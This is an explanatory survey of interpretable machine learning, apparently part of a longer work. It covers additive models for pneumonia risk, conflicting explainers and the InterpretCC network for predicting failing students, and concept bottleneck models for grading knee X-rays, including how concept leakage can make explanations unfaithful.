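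The better target is untreated risk, which *From algorithms to action* (2022) defines as the outcome a patient would have with no treatment or only a baseline treatment. A randomised trial would show it in the control group. Estimating it from records requires that no unknown variable influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is a strong assumption when doctors respond to how ill a patient looks. Caruana and colleagues accept that their model is not causal. They point out that varying patients' care just to obtain better data is usually unethical. Researchers therefore have to learn from the records they have, but if the model is readable, doctors can at least object to what it has learned.

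### When features share the credit

Blood urea and creatinine, two of the 46 features, both reflect how well the kidneys work. Suppose they always rose together, and that high readings of both should add 0.6 to the risk score. The model could add 0.6 for urea and nothing for creatinine, add 0.3 for each, or add 0.9 for urea and subtract 0.3 for creatinine. All three versions make the same predictions, so they are equally accurate. A doctor who saw the third might think the creatinine curve was an error like the one for asthma and delete it. The model would then overstate the risk for everyone with failing kidneys.

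Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, showed this with artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three features. They trained one neural additive model on those three features and another with one of the three replaced by a related feature. The models had similar errors (0.528 and 0.539) but attributed the outcome to different features. The problem gets worse as the curves become more flexible, so it affects neural additive models more than older additive models. Each set of graphs accurately describes its own model, but the graphs from a second, equally good model can lead to a different explanation for the same patient.

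Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one. Agarwal and colleagues similarly plot the curves of many separately trained networks on the same graph, so readers can see where the curves differ.

Because correlated features can share credit for a prediction, Agarwal and colleagues advise keeping a problematic feature in the model during training and removing its curve afterwards. If asthma were left out from the start, the model could instead lower its risk estimate for features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, where the effect would be harder to find.

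### Inputs that nobody can read

Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models are interpretable only if their features are. The owners of one of their datasets, on credit-card fraud, had replaced nearly all the original features with mathematical mixtures of them to protect confidentiality. The model was accurate and its graphs were exact, but a fraud investigator could do nothing with a curve for an unnamed mixture.

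Pixels are no better as inputs, because the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. A curve relating its brightness to the risk of death would mean nothing. The pneumonia model used X-rays only through findings, such as a collapsed lung, that somebody had already read from the picture. Agarwal and colleagues left images and language to future work. A later case covers networks that predict such findings themselves and let a doctor correct them.

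A model can have too many features for people to follow, even when each one is meaningful. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. It performed as well as the best of the other methods they tried, but they could show only the six largest terms for each of three patients, and they acknowledged that six terms could not fully explain a prediction. InterpretCC, the network in the next case, avoids such long lists.

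The curves can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in models such as EBMs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. His alternative allows each pair only one simple, smooth shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

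In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors add that most methods perform about equally well on tabular data (data in rows and columns). The pneumonia results fit this view, since all the methods tested in 2015 scored within 0.015 of each other.

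*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own study compares 16 interpretable methods only with one another, on 216 datasets. The results can help someone choose an interpretable model, but they don't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using one.

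A better test is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built from 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 10 datasets out of 11. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The ratings below are from *TabAbax* (November 2026). Classification means predicting a category, such as death or survival, and regression means predicting a quantity, such as a price.

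| Method | All 51 datasets | Classification (38) | Regression (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1,336 | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| EBM | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 1,151 | 1,130 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 949 | 1,027 | 397 |

(All but Kumo-Tabular are the versions with tuned settings.)

The EBM, an additive model, still does well against the opaque methods of 2015. It beats random forests overall, and XGBoost should beat it only about 60% of the time in classification. XGBoost's lead is much larger in regression. Foundation models, which are first trained on a great many other tables, are far ahead of everything else. By these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 70 datasets for every one on which it loses.

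Elo scores reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, had 21% lower error than the EBM, 18% lower than XGBoost and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular. If error means 1 − AUC, a 21% reduction would raise a model's AUC from 0.857 to 0.887, so it would rank three more pairs in every hundred correctly. The EBM's accuracy gap is meaningful and may still be growing. A version of TabPFN-3 led the TabArena results in *TabPFN-3* (2026), published in May, but by November the standard version was in twelfth place.

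The gap depends on the data. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained TabPFN on each dataset, used a post-hoc method to find the combinations of features it relied on most often, and added four of these to an EBM as terms. On regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features, this EBM did better than XGBoost, with an average rank of about 2.3 against 3.3, though TabPFN was still ahead at 1.6. If the post-hoc method picks a poor combination, the EBM may lose accuracy, but its terms still add up exactly to its prediction. Some of the combinations may involve three features, which makes them hard to show on a graph.

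None of these benchmarks measures the quality of admission decisions. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the pneumonia model's AUC on hospital records, because the pattern in those records is real. A foundation model that predicts the same records more accurately probably uses the pattern too, but a doctor would have no asthma curve to question.

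## Warning teachers about failing students: conflicting explanations and a network built to avoid them

Online courses record every click a student makes, and researchers mostly use neural networks to predict from these records who will pass. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) used data from five courses from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They turned each student's clicks on videos and quizzes into 42 features per week, such as the time spent on problems and the average delay before watching a new lecture. A network then processes the weeks in order and estimates the probability that the student will pass.

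A logistic regression on the first two weeks' grades was enough to pick out about 56,000 of the roughly 76,000 students as almost certain to fail, so only the rest needed a network. For the remaining students on a course in digital signal processing, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passing students and the share of failing students that the model gets right, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because about 73% of these students failed, so a model that predicted failure for everyone would score 73%.

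That network used clicks from the whole course, so its predictions came too late to serve as warnings. A teacher needs a prediction in the first few weeks, with enough explanation to choose an intervention, such as a reminder about the videos or tutoring for the quizzes.

### Three ways to explain one prediction

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all explain a network after it has been trained. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for treating the network as a black box, because developers can then use any model and choose a form of explanation that suits the reader.

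LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a student's record and runs the network on each one. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the network's predictions, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original record. The weights in that sum are the explanation. By default, LIME reports at most ten features.

SHAP divides the prediction among the features the way game theorists divide winnings among players. Suppose the network predicts a 30% chance of passing with no data about a student, 50% with only the quiz data, 40% with only the video data, and 80% with both. The quizzes add 20 points if they come first and 40 if they come after the videos, so their score is the average, 30. The videos add 10 or 30 points, so their score is 20. The two scores add up to the 50 points between 30% and 80%. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods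 for interpreting model predictions*, show that only one set of additive scores has certain desirable properties.

SHAP is still an approximation in practice. With 42 features there are more than four trillion combinations, so the usual software samples only some of them. It fills in the "unknown" features with values from other students, which can create an impossible student, such as one who watched ten hours of video without a single click. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that a network's output is unpredictable on inputs unlike its training data.

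Counterfactual methods test how changes to a student's record affect the prediction. DiCE searches for the smallest change that would turn a predicted fail into a pass, while CEM looks for what must stay absent from the record for the prediction to hold. These methods took 30 minutes per student in the experiments of Swamy, Krco and colleagues. In credit decisions, counterfactuals can also serve as advice to the applicant.

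The methods measure different things, so their answers can differ even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a network predicts failure for anyone who has submitted fewer than five quizzes, and a student has submitted none. If LIME's altered copies of the student have only one or two quizzes, the prediction doesn't change and LIME gives quizzes a score of zero. SHAP compares the student with classmates who submitted ten, so it gives quizzes a large score. A teacher who saw only LIME's list would see no reason to consider quizzes.

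### Explainers that contradict each other

Swamy, Krco and colleagues ran five explainers on the same networks, for 100 students from each course. On the signal processing course, LIME placed all the importance in the second half of the course, while CEM also gave weight to what students did in the first week. When the researchers plotted the importance scores from every course, the points clustered by explainer rather than by course, which means the choice of explainer affected the explanation more than the course did.

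Part of this gap comes from LIME's limit of ten features, which produces a few large scores where SHAP produces many small ones. LIME still differed from the other four methods when the researchers compared only how the methods ranked the features. On one course, though, those four agreed well with each other.

Explanations that disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a student are worse for a teacher than ones that disagree about how much it matters. A follow-up study, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), found the first kind of disagreement in two courses, over the number of different quiz problems a student had attempted. In SHAP's explanations, a high number counted against the student, while in LIME's it was neutral or counted in the student's favour. A teacher who believed LIME might set more problems, and one who believed SHAP would not.

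Explanation methods also conflict outside education. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such explanations at work. Of these, 88% almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 84% had seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order, or showed a different direction of effect. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the scores because the methods use different scales.

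Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. For two explanations A and B, feature agreement is

|top k features of A ∩ top k features of B| / k,

or the share of the top k features that the two have in common. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its effect has the same direction in both. The researchers then compared six explainers on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the criminal records, feature agreement was fairly high, but the data had only seven features and k was five. Two lists of five drawn at random from seven features would share 71% on average. Stricter measures showed more conflict, and for most pairs of explainers on news articles, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank.

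Photographs were a partial exception. LIME and SHAP, which score patches of a picture, ranked the patches in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). Methods that score individual pixels disagreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.001 for one pair.

There is no known correct explanation to check the explainers against. Swamy, Krco and colleagues tried to derive one from the curriculum. Week 9 of the signal processing course builds on weeks 5 and 6, so they expected a good explanation of week 9 results to point to those weeks. LIME mostly pointed to week 9 itself. It may still have described the network correctly, because the network may not have used the earlier weeks either.

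Practitioners have no better way to resolve these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed a second group pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Asking the experts

If the software can't show which explanation is right, a school might ask experienced teachers. Swamy, Du and colleagues tried this with 26 university educators. The educators first said which features they expected to matter. Then they saw three unnamed explanations: one from LIME, one from SHAP, and one that the researchers had made false by swapping signs of passing with signs of failing.

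The educators had no consistent favourite and often chose the false explanation. Swamy, Frej and Käser report that the educators' preferences mostly followed their prior beliefs. Yet more than 85% of the educators could use the findings to plan course changes. Being able to plan from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is true.

Another approach is to train the network so that its explainers agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the explainers disagree. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* explores a related kind of training for student data. Teachers would at least no longer receive opposite advice. But two explainers that miss the same things also agree, so agreement does not establish that either is faithful.

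### A network that selects its own inputs

InterpretCC, the network that Swamy, Montariol and colleagues built in response, has no separate explainer. It selects a few inputs for each student and predicts from those, and the list of selected inputs is the explanation. The simpler version, feature gating, computes f(M(x)), where x is the student's record, M a mask that hides most of it, and f the network that makes the prediction. It works in four steps:

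1. A gate, which is a small network, reads the whole record and gives each feature j a number aⱼ.
2. The gate converts this number to yⱼ = σ((aⱼ + g₁ − g₂) / T). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, g₁ and g₂ are random draws from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and T is a setting, here 1.
3. If yⱼ is above a threshold, such as 0.5, feature j is active. The mask hides every inactive feature.
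4. The network f predicts pass or fail from the active features.

The random draws are for training, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error. A small change to the gate usually leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged, so it doesn't show which direction reduces the error. InterpretCC therefore uses the hard decision to make the prediction and the smooth value yⱼ to calculate the next adjustment. The randomness also activates features that the gate would otherwise leave out. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature with aⱼ = 1.2 is active in about 77% of draws. A penalty for active features keeps their number low. After training, the randomness must be off, or the same student could get a different explanation each time.

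The other version, group routing, selects whole groups of features. People define the groups, and each group has its own network, called an expert. The prediction is

Σ G(x)ᵢ · fᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the part of the record that belongs to group i, fᵢ is that group's expert, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the gate gives it. Groups below the threshold get a weight of 0. For the online courses, one set of groups came from research on learning: effort, consistency, regularity, proactivity, control and assessment.

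Suppose that for a student in week 4, the gate gives effort a weight of 0.7, proactivity 0.3, and the other four groups 0. The effort expert receives only the student's time online and video clicks, both low, and estimates a 0.20 chance of passing. The proactivity expert receives data showing that the student watches lectures soon after their release, and estimates a 0.60 chance. The predicted chance of passing is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32, so the student will probably fail.

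The teacher can use this explanation to judge the warning. If she knows that the student downloads the videos and watches them offline, the low click count means little, and she has a reason to doubt the warning. She still cannot see how the effort expert computes its output, so she does not know whether the clicks or the hours mattered more.

### How accurate is it?

The table shows balanced accuracy after the first 40% of each of the four courses, and ordinary accuracy for the other data. The two alternatives are neural additive models, discussed earlier in the pneumonia case, and the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which form their own concepts during training.

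| Data | Plain network | Feature gating | Group routing | Neural additive model | Self-explaining network (concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing course | 82.81 | 90.75 | 84.90 | 85.20 | 81.50 |
| Geomatics course | 72.96 | 71.92 | 81.58 | 65.12 | 70.90 |
| Water treatment course | 73.93 | 82.89 | 78.34 | 73.11 | 75.10 |
| African cities course | 74.90 | 77.80 | 72.08 | 71.39 | 69.99 |
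| Breast cancer | 89.70 | 78.19 | 94.85 | 88.77 | 85.26 |
| News topics | 89.93 | 85.72 | 90.35 | – | – |
| Film reviews | 91.12 | 88.21 | 91.75 | – | – |
| Artificial data | 86.67 | 89.51 | 89.47 | 87.85 | 84.67 |

On the courses, feature gating used only about 10% of the 45 features, four or five per student, and usually matched or beat the plain network. Swamy, Frej and Käser suggest that hiding features can reduce noise. The clear exception was the breast cancer data, where feature gating scored more than 11 points below the plain network even though it used about 40% of the features. Group routing beat the plain network on that data.

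These differences are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the group routing column shows the best of three groupings for each course. The breast cancer test set had 57 of the 569 patients, so group routing's lead over the plain network there is about three patients.

An appendix reports another experiment on the signal processing course, also after four weeks but with 97 features. The best gated network had a balanced accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for the plain network. But the plain network had the higher ordinary accuracy, 83.5% compared with 76.8%. If 23% of the test students passed, as on the whole course, these figures imply that the plain network caught 99% of the failing students but also flagged 69% of those who would pass. It flagged about 92% of the class in total, which hardly helps a teacher choose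 whom to support. On the same assumption, the gated network wrongly flagged only 23% of passing students but missed 23% of the failing ones.

Much of this difference could come from the threshold each network uses to separate pass from fail. The plain network had a slightly higher AUC (0.858 against 0.823), which measures how well a network ranks students regardless of threshold. A school could probably have made the plain network more selective just by moving its threshold. The main comparison does not report AUC, so the eight-point lead in the table may also come largely from the thresholds.

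An explanation can also mislead if people have mislabeled the inputs, even when the network selects those inputs exactly as the explanation describes. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues describe the 30 features in the breast cancer dataset as ten measurements from each of three cell nuclei, and they gave each "cell" its own expert. According to the dataset's documentation, the features are the mean, standard error and worst value of ten measurements over all the nuclei in an image. A doctor who read that the prediction rested on "cell 3" would therefore look for a cell that does not exist.

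### Does a prediction rest only on the groups shown?

The InterpretCC paper says that the network supports statements of the form "predicted to be X because and only because" the case belonged to categories A and B. This is a stronger claim than anyone could make for LIME or SHAP. It is not quite true, because the gate that selects the active groups uses all the features, even though the experts receive only the active groups.

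Suppose the invented student had better quiz marks, and this led the gate to give effort a weight of 0.2 and proactivity 0.8. The same two groups are active, and because their features are unchanged, both experts give the same answers as before. The prediction is now 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.52, a pass. The quiz marks changed the outcome, but the explanation lists only effort and proactivity.

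The choice of groups can carry information even without the weights. At the extreme, the gate could make the whole prediction itself by sending every student it predicts will fail to the effort expert and everyone else to the proactivity expert. The effort expert would only need to output "fail" every time, whatever the student's hours and clicks, and the teacher would be told that effort was the reason.

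Jethani and colleagues showed that networks do learn such codes when the part that selects and the part that predicts train together. One method, L2X, identified handwritten digits from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy, because the selecting part recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose. The researchers then trained a separate model on randomly chosen pixels, so that it could not learn the code. Given L2X's chosen pixels, this model was right only 11.4% of the time, close to guessing. On chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same check.

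Such networks can also omit from their explanations the feature that determined which others they selected. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray will be more informative about a patient with chest pain. A selecting network can use the blood test to select the scan, then list only the scan in its explanation. In a course, quiz marks could similarly determine which other features the network selects but be missing from the explanation.

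Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this problem leakage and give a small example. Two features are each 0 or 1, independently, and the outcome is their sum:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the predicting part sees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
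| 1 | 0 | feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

One term of a two-term sum should not be enough to work out the total, but the predicting part is always right here because its input in each row also reveals the hidden value. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection is free of leakage if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. Under this condition, two students with the same effort and proactivity would have the same chance of getting an explanation that names only those two groups, whatever their quiz marks, but InterpretCC's gate does not guarantee this.

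Swamy, Montariol and colleagues did not run a check like that of Jethani and colleagues to see how much leakage occurs, but one result in their appendix suggests that there may be some. After six weeks of the signal processing course, a gated network activated about 21 of 97 features per student and had a balanced accuracy of 92.7. The researchers then removed all but the activated features from the data, so that the gate could not read the others either, and trained the same kind of network again. Balanced accuracy fell to 78.8. After four weeks the fall was smaller, from 77.0 to 74.3. If the removed features had never been active for any student, the first network could have used them only through its gate. But the appendix does not define "activated" precisely, so some of the loss may come from features that were active for a few students.

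One of two repairs is REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, which trains the predicting part on random selections so that it never learns to read a code. Its accuracy on digits was 93.8%, or 86.7% under the separate check. Two radiologists ranked its selections on chest X-rays far above those of L2X and two similar methods. But REAL-X's selecting part still receives the whole input, so it could predict that a student will fail and then select the features that look worst.

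Oosterhuis and colleagues remove that possibility as well. Their method, SUWR, begins with every feature hidden and chooses the first one without using any information about the student. It chooses each later feature using only the values already uncovered, and it cannot undo a choice. A teacher might read that the network uncovered the quiz marks, which were low, then uncovered the time online and stopped. This network's prediction would rest only on the features shown, but the teacher could not fully follow how, because the final step is still a neural network. In their experiments, SUWR predicted about as well as the best existing methods while using few features.

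An accurate label for InterpretCC would be longer than the one its makers propose. The expert subnetworks used only effort and proactivity, but the network may have used anything in the student's record to choose and weight those groups.

### What teachers thought of the explanations

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues asked 56 teachers to compare explanations from four models for four students on the signal processing course. Each explanation came as a short text with a graph. One text gave a predicted fail and named two features, the average time between attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems, adding that the model had used only these. The teachers rated every explanation from 1 to 5:

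| Criterion | Feature gating | Group routing | Self-explaining network | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionability | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Conciseness | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |

Teachers rated InterpretCC's feature gating best overall, though the self-explaining network scored slightly higher on completeness. InterpretCC's group routing scored below the self-explaining network on both trustworthiness and completeness.

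The researchers acknowledge that the ratings also depend on how they presented each model. For the self-explaining network, teachers saw five concepts with names like "Concept 3", each with scores for 180 combinations of feature and week. For the neural additive model, they saw 15 of its 180 scores, including the five with the least effect. A better chart might have narrowed the gap in ratings, but a model that uses two features is easier to present well than one that uses 180.

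"Trustworthiness" meant that an explanation helped the teacher judge whether to trust the model. The teachers could not check that judgement because they did not know how accurate the models were or whether the four students had passed. Educators in the earlier interviews often chose a false explanation, so the teachers' confidence in an explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful.

"Actionability" meant that the explanation helped the teacher know how to give feedback. The teachers did not choose whom to help, and nobody measured whether their feedback would have worked. A student who rushes between quiz attempts may be guessing because she does not understand the material. Telling her to wait longer between attempts would change the feature, and perhaps the prediction, without teaching her the material.

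*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, later work from the same group, adds interviews with 20 learning scientists about inconsistent explanations and a study in which 114 university students judged how actionable mid-semester feedback was. It also introduces iLLuMinaTE, which uses a language model to turn explanations into readable advice. This may make the explanations easier to understand, but the rewriting is another step at which the advice can depart from what the network computed.

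One experiment in education did measure decisions, and its result was less encouraging. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The language model GPT-4 advised them, and the researchers chose cases so that its advice was right 80% of the time. Participants were right about 70% of the time without advice and somewhat more often with it, but no group reached the 80% they would have scored by always following the advice.

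Adding GPT-4's written reasons to its verdict did not significantly improve accuracy, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether right or wrong. The tutors' error rate rose from 66% to 75% when GPT-4 was wrong and fell from 21% to 16% when it was right. Their time per case rose from about six seconds to ten. GPT-4's reasons are not guaranteed to reflect how it reached its verdict, so this is not a test of InterpretCC. But InterpretCC's short explanations could also make a wrong warning more convincing, and the teachers' ratings could not have revealed this.

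## X-ray grading through medical concepts that a doctor can correct

The teachers who rated InterpretCC could read its explanations but could not correct them. Its input features also had names, such as the time spent on problems, whereas an X-ray gives a network only pixels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) addresses both problems with a network that first predicts medical findings, such as a bone spur, from the X-ray and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can change it and get a new prediction.

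Koh and colleagues' main example is knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, using findings such as bone spurs, hardened bone and a narrowed joint space. The researchers merged the two lowest grades, so their scale runs from 0 to 3. Their network predicts severity scores for ten findings, each in one part of the knee.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

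The network has two parts:

c = g(x), y = f(c),

where x is the X-ray, c the list of ten findings and y the grade. The second part, f, receives only those ten numbers, which form the "bottleneck". Training requires X-rays for which radiologists have recorded both the findings and the grade, and there are three ways to do it:

- Independent training fits g to the recorded findings and, separately, fits f to predict the grade from the recorded findings. The two parts work together only once training is over.
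- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the findings that g predicts. If g tends to underrate bone spurs, f can learn to allow for it.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising Σᵢ [L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

In the joint formula, L measures error. The first term is the error in the grade of X-ray i, the second adds up the errors in its findings, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network, and its ten middle numbers need not mean anything to a doctor.

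Here is an invented X-ray with three findings instead of ten. For simplicity, the second part is a weighted sum rather than the small neural network in the paper.

| Finding | Predicted severity | Weight | Share of grade | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bone spur on the thigh bone | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hardened shin bone | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
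| Baseline | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grade | – | – | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The network's prediction is close to grade 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur's severity to 0, which lowers the prediction to about grade 1. Her correction affects only this patient, whereas an edit to a curve in the additive pneumonia model affects every patient. If she is unsure about the joint space, she can make it one step narrower in the model and see the predicted grade rise by 0.6. This doesn't show that narrowing makes the disease worse, because a finding can help predict the grade without causing the disease.

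### Accuracy in 2020, before and after corrections

Earlier networks of this kind had been less accurate than ordinary ones, but Koh and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on 36,369 knee X-rays. The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.418 grades with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. But the ordinary network did better on photographs of 200 bird species, misidentifying 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two methods.

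The researchers tested corrections without a doctor, by replacing predicted findings with the recorded ones. They started with the finding whose replacement had helped most on separate data. Two replacements reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten findings were replaced, because its second part had learned from recorded findings. A joint network with a very small λ got slightly worse with corrections. Corrections also helped less when f was a single weighted sum, the version a doctor could most easily follow, and the researchers could not explain why.

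The data may exaggerate the benefit. Radiologists recorded these findings, except for joint-space narrowing, only for patients who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A recorded zero can therefore mean that the patient never had arthritis, which partly reveals the grade. A radiologist correcting the model's findings on a new X-ray would not have that information.

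### Scores that carry hidden information

The score for one finding can also carry information about another. For example, a network might score each finding from 0 to 1 and display anything above 0.5 as "present". Its list includes bone spurs but not cysts, although cysts also point to severe disease. During joint training, the error in the grade falls if g gives a bone spur score of 0.51 to knees with only a spur and 0.58 to knees with a spur and a cyst, and f maps 0.51 to grade 2 and 0.58 to grade 3.

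The doctor sees "bone spur: present" for both knees and would conclude that the spur accounts for the second knee's grade 3, when the cyst made the difference. Corrections also stop working properly. If she confirms the spur in the first knee by setting its score to 1, the grade jumps from 2 to 3, although she has only agreed with the network. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can make such a model less accurate, because the doctor's value contains only the concept's intended meaning.

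This is concept leakage. It resembles the leakage in InterpretCC, where the choice of feature groups could carry information about features outside those groups.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong leakage in the knee data. They trained networks whose bottleneck held a single finding. Predictions from the radiologists' record of a single finding had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding, and the networks should have done about as well if their scores carried only that finding. The jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten findings. Sequential and independent training gave errors much nearer to those of the recorded findings.

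Even with sequential training, concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts themselves. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the pictures. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which is useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second network still told them apart with 69% accuracy from the concept scores, where guessing would give 50%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

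Leakage is worse when the list of concepts omits something important. In another of their experiments, the network had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. Those two signs alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the answer whenever the first two differ. The jointly trained network reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third sign.

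### Remedies for leakage and their cost

Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Its second part learns from recorded findings, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the scores. Independent training was slightly less accurate for knees (an error of 0.435 instead of 0.418), and the difference was larger for birds (24.0% wrong instead of 19.9%).

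Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f, so that 0.51 and 0.58 become the same number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls these "hard" bottlenecks an ad hoc solution. Rounding also removes information that a doctor would want the network to use, such as the difference between a doubtful spur and an obvious one. Rounded scores can still leak information, because ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digits. They also gave the network an extra, unnamed slot for whatever the list omitted, but the slot did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked.

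Developers can at least measure the problem. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, uses the score

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, I(ĉ, y) the part of it that the predicted concept removes, and I(c, y) the part that the true concept removes. If knowing whether a knee really has a spur removes 30% of the uncertainty and the network's spur score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15.

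A low leakage value does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.052 for the ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers to gain accuracy. An energy-based model had almost none (0.002), but only because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A doctor could trust what its concept scores meant but learn nothing from them about why it gave the answer.

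### Findings labelled by software

Koh's method needs experts to record every finding on the training images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes this as a substantial burden, so researchers have looked for labels that take less work to produce. One source is the reports radiologists have already written. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) extracted ten concepts from chest X-ray reports by matching patterns in the text, with strict rules for negation so that "no fracture" does not count as a fracture. These labels omit anything the report omits, and a radiologist may not mention a harmless finding.

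A vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text, can also label images by scoring how well a phrase such as "narrow joint space" fits each one. Label-free concept bottleneck models work this way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested the label-free model and found that it leaked strongly, because its second part picked up information about the answer from the unrounded scores. One test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels have no connection with the pictures, so if the model still predicts well, the information must have come through a leak.

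The accuracy of automatic concepts varies considerably between findings. *RadPRISM* (2026) trained a model on chest X-rays with supervision from their reports. On two sets of images, readers rated 97% and 99% of its predictions about central venous lines as correct, but only 77% and 73% of those about feeding tubes. For the heart, they rated about 85% as correct on both sets. If each of ten findings were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right for only about one patient in five, and the doctor would have something to correct for the other four.

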